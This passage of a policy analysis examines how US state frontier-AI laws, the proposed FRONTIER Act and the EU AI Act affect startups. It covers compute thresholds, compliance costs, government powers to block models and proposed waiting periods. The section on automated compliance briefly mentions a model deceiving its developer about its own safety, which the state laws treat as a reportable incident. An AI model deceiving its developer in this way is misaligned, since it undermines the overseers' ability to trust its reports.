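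xAI shows how much the rule on affiliates can matter. You and Bye put its annual revenue rate below $1 billion before it merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, so on AI revenue alone it might not have passed the $500 million test. SpaceX's revenue now counts too. Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google is worth about $26 billion a year to SpaceX, before any income from rockets or satellites. xAI, now a division of SpaceX called SpaceXAI, is therefore in the upper tier in all three states. It probably belongs in the FRONTIER Act's top tier as well, since SpaceX's capital spending was $20.7 billion in 2025 and The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* says the largest part went to AI. The doubt is whether chips that SpaceX rents to other companies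 count as its own AI development.

### Well-funded challengers

The younger companies are harder to place, because few of them publish the numbers that the laws use.

| Company | Largest known training run | Revenue | State laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | About 2.1 × 10^25 (2024); later runs undisclosed | Under $1 billion a year | Exempt unless it passes 10^26 | Exempt unless it passes 10^26 |
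| Reflection AI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | If above 10^26, lower tier until revenue passes $500 million | If above 10^26, second tier once revenue passes $50 million and spending reaches $1 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | As for Reflection AI | As for Reflection AI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | As for Reflection AI | As for Reflection AI |
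| Cursor | Undisclosed | $3 billion a year (April 2026); now part of SpaceX | If above 10^26, upper tier at once | If above 10^26, probably top tier at once |

Mistral is the clearest case of a challenger that European law covers but American law, on present evidence, does not. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Mistral Large 2 is twice the EU's upper threshold and about a fifth of the American one. Being French would not exempt Mistral from the American state laws, which apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The same applies to Chinese challengers such as Moonshot, which investors recently valued at $50 billion.

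Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, is probably the best real example of the kind of company a16z worries about. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*, and has held talks about another round at $25 billion. It unveiled a model called Beam in October 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) gave no training compute for Beam but reported billion-dollar deals for computing power with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius. A billion dollars would pay for three or four runs of 10^26 operations even at on-demand prices, so Reflection AI can afford to cross the threshold.

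If it does, its duties will depend heavily on which law applies. Until its yearly revenue reached $500 million, the state laws would require it to publish a short report for each model and report serious incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, it could need a safety framework and a yearly audit as soon as revenue passed $50 million, because the computing deals alone might take its spending past $1 billion. Most companies that reach 10^26 through their own research would probably also spend more than $1 billion, given how much they spend on experiments before the final run.

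Former OpenAI leaders founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Neither is on Epoch AI's list, and as private companies they don't have to publish their revenue or spending. If either trained a model above 10^26 operations with little or no revenue, it would be in the lowest tier of every American law, regardless of how much money it had raised.

Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere, had the opposite profile. Its annual revenue rate rose from $100 million in early 2025 to over $2 billion a year later. If it grew at a steady rate, its revenue for the year was around $600 million, above the states' threshold. But Cursor relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that a shortage of computing power limited its own training. The laws apply only to companies with a frontier model, whatever their revenue, so Cursor was exempt as long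 as its own training stayed below 10^26 operations.

Cursor's position changed somewhat on August 14, 2026, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company. The state laws add up the revenue of affiliates but not their training compute. Under the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to count as a frontier developer, so Cursor doesn't become one just because its sister company is. If Cursor trains a frontier model of its own, however, its affiliates' revenue will put it in the upper tier immediately.

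### Does a company worth billions count as a startup?

PitchBook (2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion, Anthropic at $380 billion and xAI at $250 billion in February 2026. These are three of the five developers that clearly belong in the upper tier, and all three are startups, or were until recently, if the term covers any young company that grew on venture capital. By that definition, frontier laws apply mainly to startups. But the upper tier contains no startups if the term covers only small companies trying to enter the market.

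The broad definition doesn't support the entrenchment argument much. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year by August. They hold well over half of the market, which makes them incumbents by any ordinary standard. A rule that burdens them doesn't entrench incumbents just because venture capitalists once funded them.

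Companies like Reflection AI and Mistral are the harder cases. They have raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but their market shares are small and their success would make the industry less concentrated. The state laws place only light requirements on such a company, even after it trains a frontier model. The EU's upper tier is stricter, and the FRONTIER Act would be too once the company began to sell.

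A typical venture-backed AI company is far below all of these thresholds. If a startup spent all of a $2 million first investment on renting H100s at the on-demand price, it could do about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the American threshold. A startup that raised $100 million and spent it all the same way would reach about 3.7 × 10^25, which is still below the American threshold but well into the EU's upper tier.

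The EU's lower tier reaches much smaller companies. Training a model with 10^23 operations, where the tier starts, costs about $270,000 at on-demand prices, which a startup can afford from its first round of funding. By May 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models that were probably above that level, around ten times as many as on its list above 10^25. Most AI startups build products on other companies' models and never train anything so large, but the EU has no revenue threshold that would exempt those that do.

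### How many more models will cross

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models (those that are state of the art, widely used or otherwise important) would pass 10^26 operations.

| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment in chips, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes that the sizes of other models, relative to the largest, will follow roughly the pattern seen since 2010, with a few close to the top and many far below. In the median scenario, the first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2028. A model at the American threshold would then need only 1% of the compute of the largest.

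These are cumulative counts of models, but the laws regulate developers. The 33 models on the earlier list came from 12 developers, just under three each. At the same ratio, 235 models would mean about 85 developers in 2030. The true number is likely to be lower, because a company that keeps releasing models for years adds several to the count. However, the model count itself may be too low, because Epoch AI leaves out models that are not notable and treats a base model and its later refinements as one.

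Early evidence suggests that the number of models above the 10^26 threshold is growing more slowly than the median projection. Epoch AI had earlier extrapolated that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024, but the first known one came in February 2025. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold, while the median projection was 10 by the start of the year and 30 by the end. Grok 4 was barely larger than Grok-3, although the largest training run grows almost fivefold a year in Epoch AI's trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how doubts about ever larger initial training runs spread in late 2024, and how the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm them.

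But a law firm's "handful" isn't an exact count, and leading developers now publish much less about their training than they used to. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025. If much of that went into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, it counts toward the state laws' thresholds, but outsiders mostly can't see it. The conservative figure of 10 models looks too low for the start of 2027 if all five leading labs have crossed the thresholds and release several models a year. There isn't enough public information to tell whether 30 is too high.

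Epoch AI's projections also bear on a16z's "time bomb" objection that cheaper chips will eventually bring hobbyists above any fixed threshold. In the median scenario, computing speed per dollar improves only about 1.3 times a year while investment in the largest run triples, so coverage spreads mainly because companies spend more. At that rate of hardware improvement, a run that costs $139 million today would still cost about $10 million in ten years, which a startup with a good funding round could afford but a hobbyist could not. Developers who move to lower precision will reach that cost somewhat sooner.

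GPU rental prices have risen recently. One-year H100 contracts fell from around $3 an hour in early 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, then rose to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported a16z's own published figures, which showed that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and B200 rents 120%. The cost of reaching the threshold won't necessarily fall every year, although the chip shortage won't last forever and newer chips do more work per hour.

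Raising the threshold would only delay the increase in the number of models covered. Epoch AI expects models to pass 10^27 about a year after they pass 10^26, and more than 100 to have passed 10^27 by 2030. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would limit the number much better, with 11 new models above it in 2030 in the median scenario and a range of 3 to 56. But developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, and a model as dangerous as today's best would no longer be covered once someone trained one with ten times the compute.

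*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommends having a way to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. In California only legislators can change either, but their delay should do small companies little harm because of the revenue test. The EU has no revenue test, and its upper threshold already takes a tenth as much compute to reach as California's, though the European Commission can raise the number without new legislation.

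### Starting from another company's model

A startup can also end up with a frontier model by modifying someone else's. Several companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and train further for far less than it costs to train a model from scratch.

A startup that spends $10,000 adapting a huge open model doesn't become a frontier developer under California's law. The adapted model can count as a frontier model, because that definition includes the compute for later changes as well as for the original training run. But a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If the open model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the startup adds 10^24, the modified model is above the threshold, but the startup has used only 1% of the required amount.

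On the natural reading, if one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25, neither has used enough to be a frontier developer, even though the model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 in total. A company that trains its own model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 does cross the threshold, because all of that compute is its own. No court has yet interpreted these words, but they protect startups that build on other companies' models much better than SB 1047 would have. That bill would have covered some fine-tuning from 3 × 10^25 operations.

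Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a third is about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, which would cost between $4 million and $7 million on H100s. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. Under the lower tier, the new provider's duties are limited to the modification, so it has to document only what it changed and the data it added.

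The EU test becomes much stricter when the startup can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, because the guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant threshold. For a model in the upper tier, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which cost $5 million to $9 million. For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which cost $46,000 to $91,000. A small company could spend the smaller amount on one ambitious project, and it would then have duties under the AI Act partly because another company had kept its training compute secret.

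## What frontier duties cost and whether they hold back challengers

A company in the upper tier of the state frontier laws probably has to spend about $2 million to $20 million a year on its duties, according to a rough calculation from assumed staffing. By comparison, a single training run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million or more on rented chips. Delay may matter more than money, because it can badly hurt a developer even when the paperwork is cheap. Federal policymakers are now debating powers to block models and a legally required waiting period.

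### A price for the duties

Sacks called Amodei's proposed requirements fixed costs but gave no amount. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter essay written while California's bill was pending, calls compliance programmes of this size expensive but gives no figure either. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects figures from other fields, including HSBC's estimate that rules against financial crime cost it $750 million to $800 million a year, a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. But a bank's compliance costs grow with its business because it has to monitor millions of customers' payments, while the work under a frontier law grows mainly with the number of models.

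The table's costs for the upper-tier duties are instead based on an assumed number of staff for each duty, at $300,000 per person a year in the low case and $1 million in the high case.

| Duty | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: writing, review, updates | 1 person: $0.3 million | 4 people: $4 million |
| Model reports and risk summaries | 2 people: $0.6 million | 8 people: $8 million |
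| Incident reporting and anonymous staff channel | Half a person: $0.15 million | 2 people: $2 million |
| Outside lawyers | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Yearly outside audit (Illinois, from 2028) | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$1.75 million** | **$21 million** |

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the total cost is between 0.35% and 4.2% of sales. The high case equals 15% of the cost of a $139 million final training run, but final runs are a small part of what developers spend. For a company that spends $139 million on final runs, the high case is at most 3.5% of its yearly research computing budget.

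The extra cost to the leading labs is smaller than the table suggests, because they would do much of this work anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs already test their models before release and use outside testers. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A newcomer without these routines would have to build them, so the same legal duty would add more to its costs.

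Even a lab with a safety policy has some extra paperwork. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a warning that a company can write one document for the law and another for real use, which would keep the cost down but also make the law less useful.

The table leaves out the cost of making models safer because the state laws don't set a safety standard. Proposals that do set one could cost far more. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving over 100 more technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards. At $1 million each, 100 specialists cost $100 million a year, almost five times the high case for the state laws. If a future law required every frontier developer to match that effort, the cost of compliance would begin to rival that of the training run.

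### The jump at $500 million

The upper-tier duties all begin at once after a company's revenue passes $500 million. *More on SB 53* compares this to France's 50-employee threshold and warns that such jumps can reduce the number of challengers that grow large enough to compete with incumbents.

A company just under the threshold only has to meet the lower-tier duties. These might cost $125,000 a year if they take a quarter of one person's time and a little legal advice, or $2 million if the company is cautious and hires expensive people. Crossing the threshold therefore adds between about $1.6 million and $19 million a year. If the company keeps ten cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs between $516 million and $690 million in revenue to earn more profit than it did just below the $500 million threshold.

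Only a company that expects its sales to level off in that range has a reason to stop growing. Young AI companies with frontier models seldom grow so slowly. One that triples its annual sales from $300 million to $900 million in a year skips the range, and its investors would lose far more if it stopped growing than the duties could cost. The jump in duties could matter for a mature company with modest growth, as in France, but such a company is unlikely to unseat OpenAI.

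*More on SB 53* also raises a concern about large companies outside the AI industry. About 9,100 American companies have sales above $500 million, and any of them would enter the upper tier with its first frontier model. They are potential challengers because they have the money to train one. However, the essay predicts that nearly all of them will license a model from someone else, with or without the law, because building one is so hard. For a retailer with $20 billion in sales, even the high estimate of compliance costs is only 0.1% of revenue. The law might also send some business to startups, since a large company could pay a small lab to build a model instead of training its own.

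The exemption for smaller companies might not last. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that these companies' models may pose serious risks in future and may require further legislation. *More on SB 53* advises companies to plan for the exemption to shrink or disappear. Startups raising money for the next five years, and their investors, can't assume the duties will stay light.

### Challengers with computing power and no sales

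A lab with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would have lower-tier duties under the state laws. Using the high figure, those duties would cost it $2 million, which is at most 1.4% of the price of one training run. Paperwork costs of that size won't keep it out of the market.

The whistleblower rules could be a larger burden, because they apply to frontier developers of every size. *More on SB 53* argued that employees could use them as a "layoff shield". An employee facing dismissal could get a court order to stop it on a fairly weak showing, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. A delay of several months could do real damage to a lab that is running out of money and needs to cut staff quickly. However, the essay bases this argument on what the text allows and gives no example of it happening. The rules also protect only staff who deal with catastrophic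 risks.

The FRONTIER Act would be harder on this kind of company. Its second tier begins at $50 million in revenue for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If the duties there cost about the same as in the table, they would take between 3.5% and 42% of revenue for a company at the $50 million threshold. They would equal between 0.5% and 6% of its spending, which must average at least $333 million a year. Spending is the better measure for a company funded by investors. By that measure the burden is noticeable, but most investors who had already put in a billion dollars would presumably pay it.

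A shortage of auditors could cost more than their fees. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece on the bill as introduced, argues that the pressure on new labs will come from the market for assessors, and asks whether a lab could meet its obligations before its capital runs out. A lab that spends $30 million a month could lose $90 million waiting three months for an auditor, but only if it couldn't release its model in the meantime. The yearly audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act check compliance with rules already in force, so a company can keep selling while the auditor works. The bill also directs the Government Accountability Office to study the assessor market every year for shortages and barriers to entry.

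Some advocates want to extend audits to smaller companies. AP reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports audits for all frontier developers. For a lab with no sales, this would add $500,000 to $5 million a year in costs, more than all its lower-tier duties combined.

Sacks has also objected to a lower computing threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that a cutoff of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the computing used to train the leading models and could burden smaller developers. He would be right about a threshold with no size test, because a training run that large costs only $14 million to $27 million on rented H100s. Anthropic's June framework uses 10^25, but its revenue and spending tests would exempt most startups. They would not exempt a lab that spends billions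 and has no sales, and Anthropic's challengers have more reason to dislike this than any other part of its proposal.

### Costs that reach startups building on other models

These laws will affect most AI startups only through their suppliers, and the direct effect on prices should be tiny. Anthropic's revenue is about $65 billion a year. If it spent $21 million a year on compliance and passed all of it on to its customers, a startup that buys $1 million of its services would pay about $320 more. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since a fixed cost gives a supplier little reason to change its price.

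Losing access to a model would be far worse. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what the company says was about 90 minutes' warning. Any startup that relied on those models alone had to switch or stop. A large company is more likely to have contracts with several suppliers and staff who can move its software between them.

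How a release delay affects startups depends on whether the developer is allowed to use the new model internally in the meantime. If it is, its engineers get months of help that is unavailable to its customers, including those that sell competing products. Amodei's November plan limits this advantage by requiring risk assessments when a frontier model begins training or internal use, and by letting the authorities block internal training as well as releases.

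SB 53 also requires a new transparency report when someone substantially modifies a frontier model. *More on SB 53* objected that the bill didn't say who had to write the report if an unrelated company made the change. An original developer that feared being held responsible for other companies' changes might stop publishing its weights, which would hurt the startups that build on them. The essay proposed adding a sentence saying that such changes create no duties for the original developer.

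The state laws still don't apply to the small custom models that Sacks worries about. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long considered small models risky too, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If lawmakers act on that concern, they will have to regulate startups directly or restrict the companies whose models startups use.

### Powers to block a model

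Suppose a young lab with only one model earns $60 million a year and spends $400 million. If a 90-day emergency order under the FRONTIER Act stopped all the lab's sales, it would lose $15 million in revenue while still spending about $100 million. The lost revenue alone would equal nearly nine months of compliance costs in the high case, or more than eight years in the low case. An established lab could keep selling its older models and would have more money to argue its case at the hearing.

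The government has already blocked models without such a law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that such improvised powers give the affected company no due process. That should worry challengers even more than incumbents, because Anthropic and OpenAI can get a meeting at the White House and a startup often can't. A statute with a hearing, a burden of proof and a time limit might therefore protect small developers better than the current approach does.

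Several proposals to let the government block AI models are under discussion. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it considers unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic drafted its own bill in October, according to Business Today, citing Politico. It would let the government act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. Amodei's November plan goes further. It would let officials stop training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if safeguards were missing, even without an immediate danger, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

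In August, Sacks called the idea of such powers "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long waits. He predicted that models would line up for tests and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Kahn replied that licensing does not necessarily lead to capture. The history of drug approval partly supports both of them, since startups kept entering the market but large companies ended up selling most of the drugs.

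If testers are scarce, models could have to queue for evaluation. Three evaluators that each need two months per model can test 18 models a year, and Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026. Under Amodei's plan, only companies at or near the frontier would have to join the queue, so it would not delay startups further behind. But a challenger that had just reached the frontier would wait alongside companies that the evaluators know better. At the FDA, that kind of familiarity gave large firms faster reviews.

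### Does a speed limit freeze the ranking?

Amodei's most unusual proposal is a waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. A developer that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

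Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, thinks the plan would favour the leading labs. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that targeting only frontier labs with large legal teams lets those incumbents write the rules and then shut others out. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* raised a similar suspicion about an earlier Anthropic statement, from June, suggesting that any market leader would want its rivals to stop trying to catch up, though it said Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere.

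An example shows when a wait protects the leader. Suppose two labs each make one unit of progress a month, and the follower is three units behind. The leader finishes a new model that speeds up its research by 25%, and the follower finishes an equally good one three months later.

| Who has to wait three months | Leader's lead after six months | Time the follower needs to close it at the new speed |
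|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.75 units | 3 months |
| Both labs | 3.75 units | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 3 units | 2.4 months |

If neither developer waits, the leader has three months of faster research before the follower gets its own new model, and extends its lead. If both wait, the lead grows in the same way three months later, and the order doesn't change. If only the leader waits, the follower gains about 18 days on the leader, and could gain a similar amount with each new generation of models.

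The result therefore depends on how the law defines a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's own rule applies to models that advance the frontier. A law with that test would slow the leading lab but not a follower that was only matching existing models. If the law instead compared each model with its developer's previous one, every lab near the frontier would face the same wait.

Followers also gain less than the 60 to 90 days might suggest, because the leader can still do research with its older models. Townhall claims that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and that the gap will close by itself unless Washington keeps it open. A wait that applied only to the leader would help close it. But the example leaves out how much each new model speeds up research, which could be by far more than a quarter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November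 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A wait sets back the lab with the newest model more when research depends more heavily on that model.

Capability thresholds would narrow the lead more. If officials stopped the first lab at a threshold until its safeguards were good enough, the others could catch up to that threshold. After that, the order would depend on who could satisfy the officials first, which would favor labs with large safety and security teams over a challenger that had spent nearly all its money on computing. Le Pogam's objection is strongest at this stage, though it applies to a few very well-funded labs and not to startups in general.

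Even equal treatment could help incumbents. If progress slows, today's best products stay the best for longer, and the companies that sell them can spend less on the next model. Sacks called a joint slowdown a cartel and told the labs to slow down on their own if they were worried. Amodei answers that voluntary promises fail as soon as one company breaks them. He called the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that slowed down alone would lose ground. OpenAI likewise wants common standards so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

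An American waiting period wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which Amodei puts at most six to twelve months behind in most cases, so they would catch up faster, as Sacks warns. Amodei wants tighter chip export controls at the same time, which would hold those labs back and protect American incumbents from foreign challengers more directly than anything in his waiting period.

### What lobbying reveals

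Large companies often support regulation. Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger studied American companies' lobbying from 1999 to 2020, classifying it partly by hand and partly with machine learning. According to *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, an investment newsletter, about two thirds of the lobbying reports with a clear position supported the regulation in question. Larger firms and firms with larger market shares supported regulation more often.

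The newsletter concludes that industry leaders like rules because compliance costs hurt their smaller rivals more. That fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but the lobbying data show only who supported a rule, not what it did to competitors. Large firms may also want one national standard in place of many state ones, or may already follow a rule and so spend little to comply. Support is also so common that it is weak evidence of a motive. For example, if leading firms support 80% of the rules that entrench them and 65% of the rules that don't, learning that they support a rule should raise a 50% estimate that it entrenches them to only 55%.

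AI companies' positions on particular bills also don't fit a simple story of capture, in which incumbents support heavy safety rules because the rules favor them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the state bills, as did Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

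Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic also supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the first of these laws to require outside audits.

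OpenAI took a more active part in the debate over the FRONTIER Act. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes Washington Examiner reports that the company's lobbyists backed regulatory provisions in the bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted a stricter approach, with mandatory government review of the most advanced models, and said that private audits alone were not enough.

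The terms a company asks for are more informative than its support for regulation. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and set a high bar for suspending a model. Those terms serve Anthropic's interests by making regulation lighter for every frontier lab, including its challengers. In a November essay, Amodei instead argued that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Townhall had complained in September that he was silent on liability because it would cost Anthropic money. The essay answers that complaint, but a better test will be whether Anthropic accepts a final bill with the terms Amodei proposed in November.

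### Can AI do the compliance work?

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, agree that AI could make compliance much cheaper. Future systems should be able to test models, compile transparency reports, watch for safety incidents and notify regulators. That would help startups most, because a seven-person company could buy work that now requires a legal department. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI could cut compliance costs below a set level.

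They expect some costs to remain, and disagree with the law professor Paul Ohm, who predicts that automation will bring compliance costs close to zero. The table above suggests why. If AI removed 80% of the cost of staff and lawyers but none of the cost of the outside audit, the high case would fall from $21 million to $8.2 million, and the audit's share would rise from about a quarter to over 60%. Auditors could use AI too, but someone independent of the developer would still have to answer for the result. Developers also have to be careful about letting a model write the report on its own safety, particularly since the state laws treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident.

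A trigger requires somebody to decide when automation is good enough, and companies that would rather not be regulated have a reason to say it isn't. The law could then take effect too late to prevent the danger it was meant to address. As O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, regulators would also have to automate their own work. Otherwise, cheaper reports would create a backlog.

Automation does the least to reduce costs that come from waiting. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a federal estimate that the average environmental impact statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million but took 1,675 days to complete. AI might cut both figures, but it can't shorten a delay that the law imposes, such as a mandatory 90-day wait.

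## AI rules that apply without a compute threshold

Use-based rules apply to AI systems because of their purpose, typically hiring, lending, insurance, housing or medical care, regardless of how much compute trained them. A 20-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants will never train a model with 10^26 operations, but by the end of 2027 it will have legal duties in Colorado, Connecticut and the European Union if it sells there. Many use-based rules also ignore company size, because a small vendor's product can screen thousands of people and wrongly rejecting an applicant does the same harm whatever the size of the vendor.

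| Rule | Main duties of the hiring-software company | Relief for small firms | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Give customers documentation and notice of important updates; keep records for three years | None by size | January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Give customers the information they need for their own notices | None by size in the hiring sections | Tools deployed from October 1, 2027 |
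| California privacy regulations | Give covered customers facts for their risk assessments, if covered itself | Most small firms fall below the privacy law's thresholds | January 1, 2027, for automated decisions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Manage risks, check data, document and test the system, run a quality system, register | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines | December 2, 2027 |

### Colorado and Connecticut

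Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the replacement, covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A score that helps decide which applicants get an interview would be covered. Customer-service triage, advertising and product recommendations aren't, so many AI startups are outside the law.

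Under the act, the hiring-software company is a "developer" and must tell the employers that buy its product, called "deployers", what the product is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it fails, and how a person should review its output. Employers must notify applicants before using the software. If they reject someone, they have 30 days to explain the software's role, and the applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The human review is required only where it is commercially reasonable. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), rules the state adopted on November 19 count cost as one factor in deciding whether a review is reasonable, but a company that refuses one must give specific evidence for its decision.

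Employers will pass some of this work back to the vendor. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that under the August draft of the rules, an employer would break the law if it couldn't explain how the software influenced a decision. Because an employer can't explain a score that its vendor doesn't understand, a small vendor may have to build explanations into its product to keep its customers, which is more work than writing the documents the act requires.

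The duties can fall on a startup while the large lab whose model it uses has none. A general-purpose chatbot is outside the act if its maker doesn't market or configure it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids them. A startup that turns such a model into a hiring tool becomes a developer. The August draft would also have required it to make reasonable efforts to get documentation from the upstream company, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A cautious lab might ban hiring uses to stay exempt, which would threaten the startup's whole business. Labs don't have to do this, because the act has other exemptions for upstream developers. The frontier laws, by contrast, put their duties on the lab.

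One clause of the act protects small vendors from large customers by voiding contract terms that would make a vendor pay for an employer's own discrimination. In a discrimination case, the vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used the software as the vendor intended. Without this clause, a large employer could demand that a 20-person vendor insure it against lawsuits, and only vendors with large balance sheets could afford to agree.

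The 2024 act had an exemption for small businesses, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the new one doesn't. The old exemption covered companies with fewer than 50 employees that *used* high-risk AI, so it wouldn't have helped a small company that sold it. The state also dropped the heaviest duties. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments among the requirements removed. The new law is almost certainly cheaper for the hiring-software company.

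Suppose the company has $4 million in revenue, and in the first year the documents Colorado requires take two months of work by an employee who costs $180,000 a year, plus $20,000 in legal advice. That comes to $50,000, or 1.25% of revenue. A rival with $1 billion in revenue might spend five times as much because it has more products, but that would be only 0.025% of its revenue. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would give a large gap, because most of the work is the same however many customers a product has.

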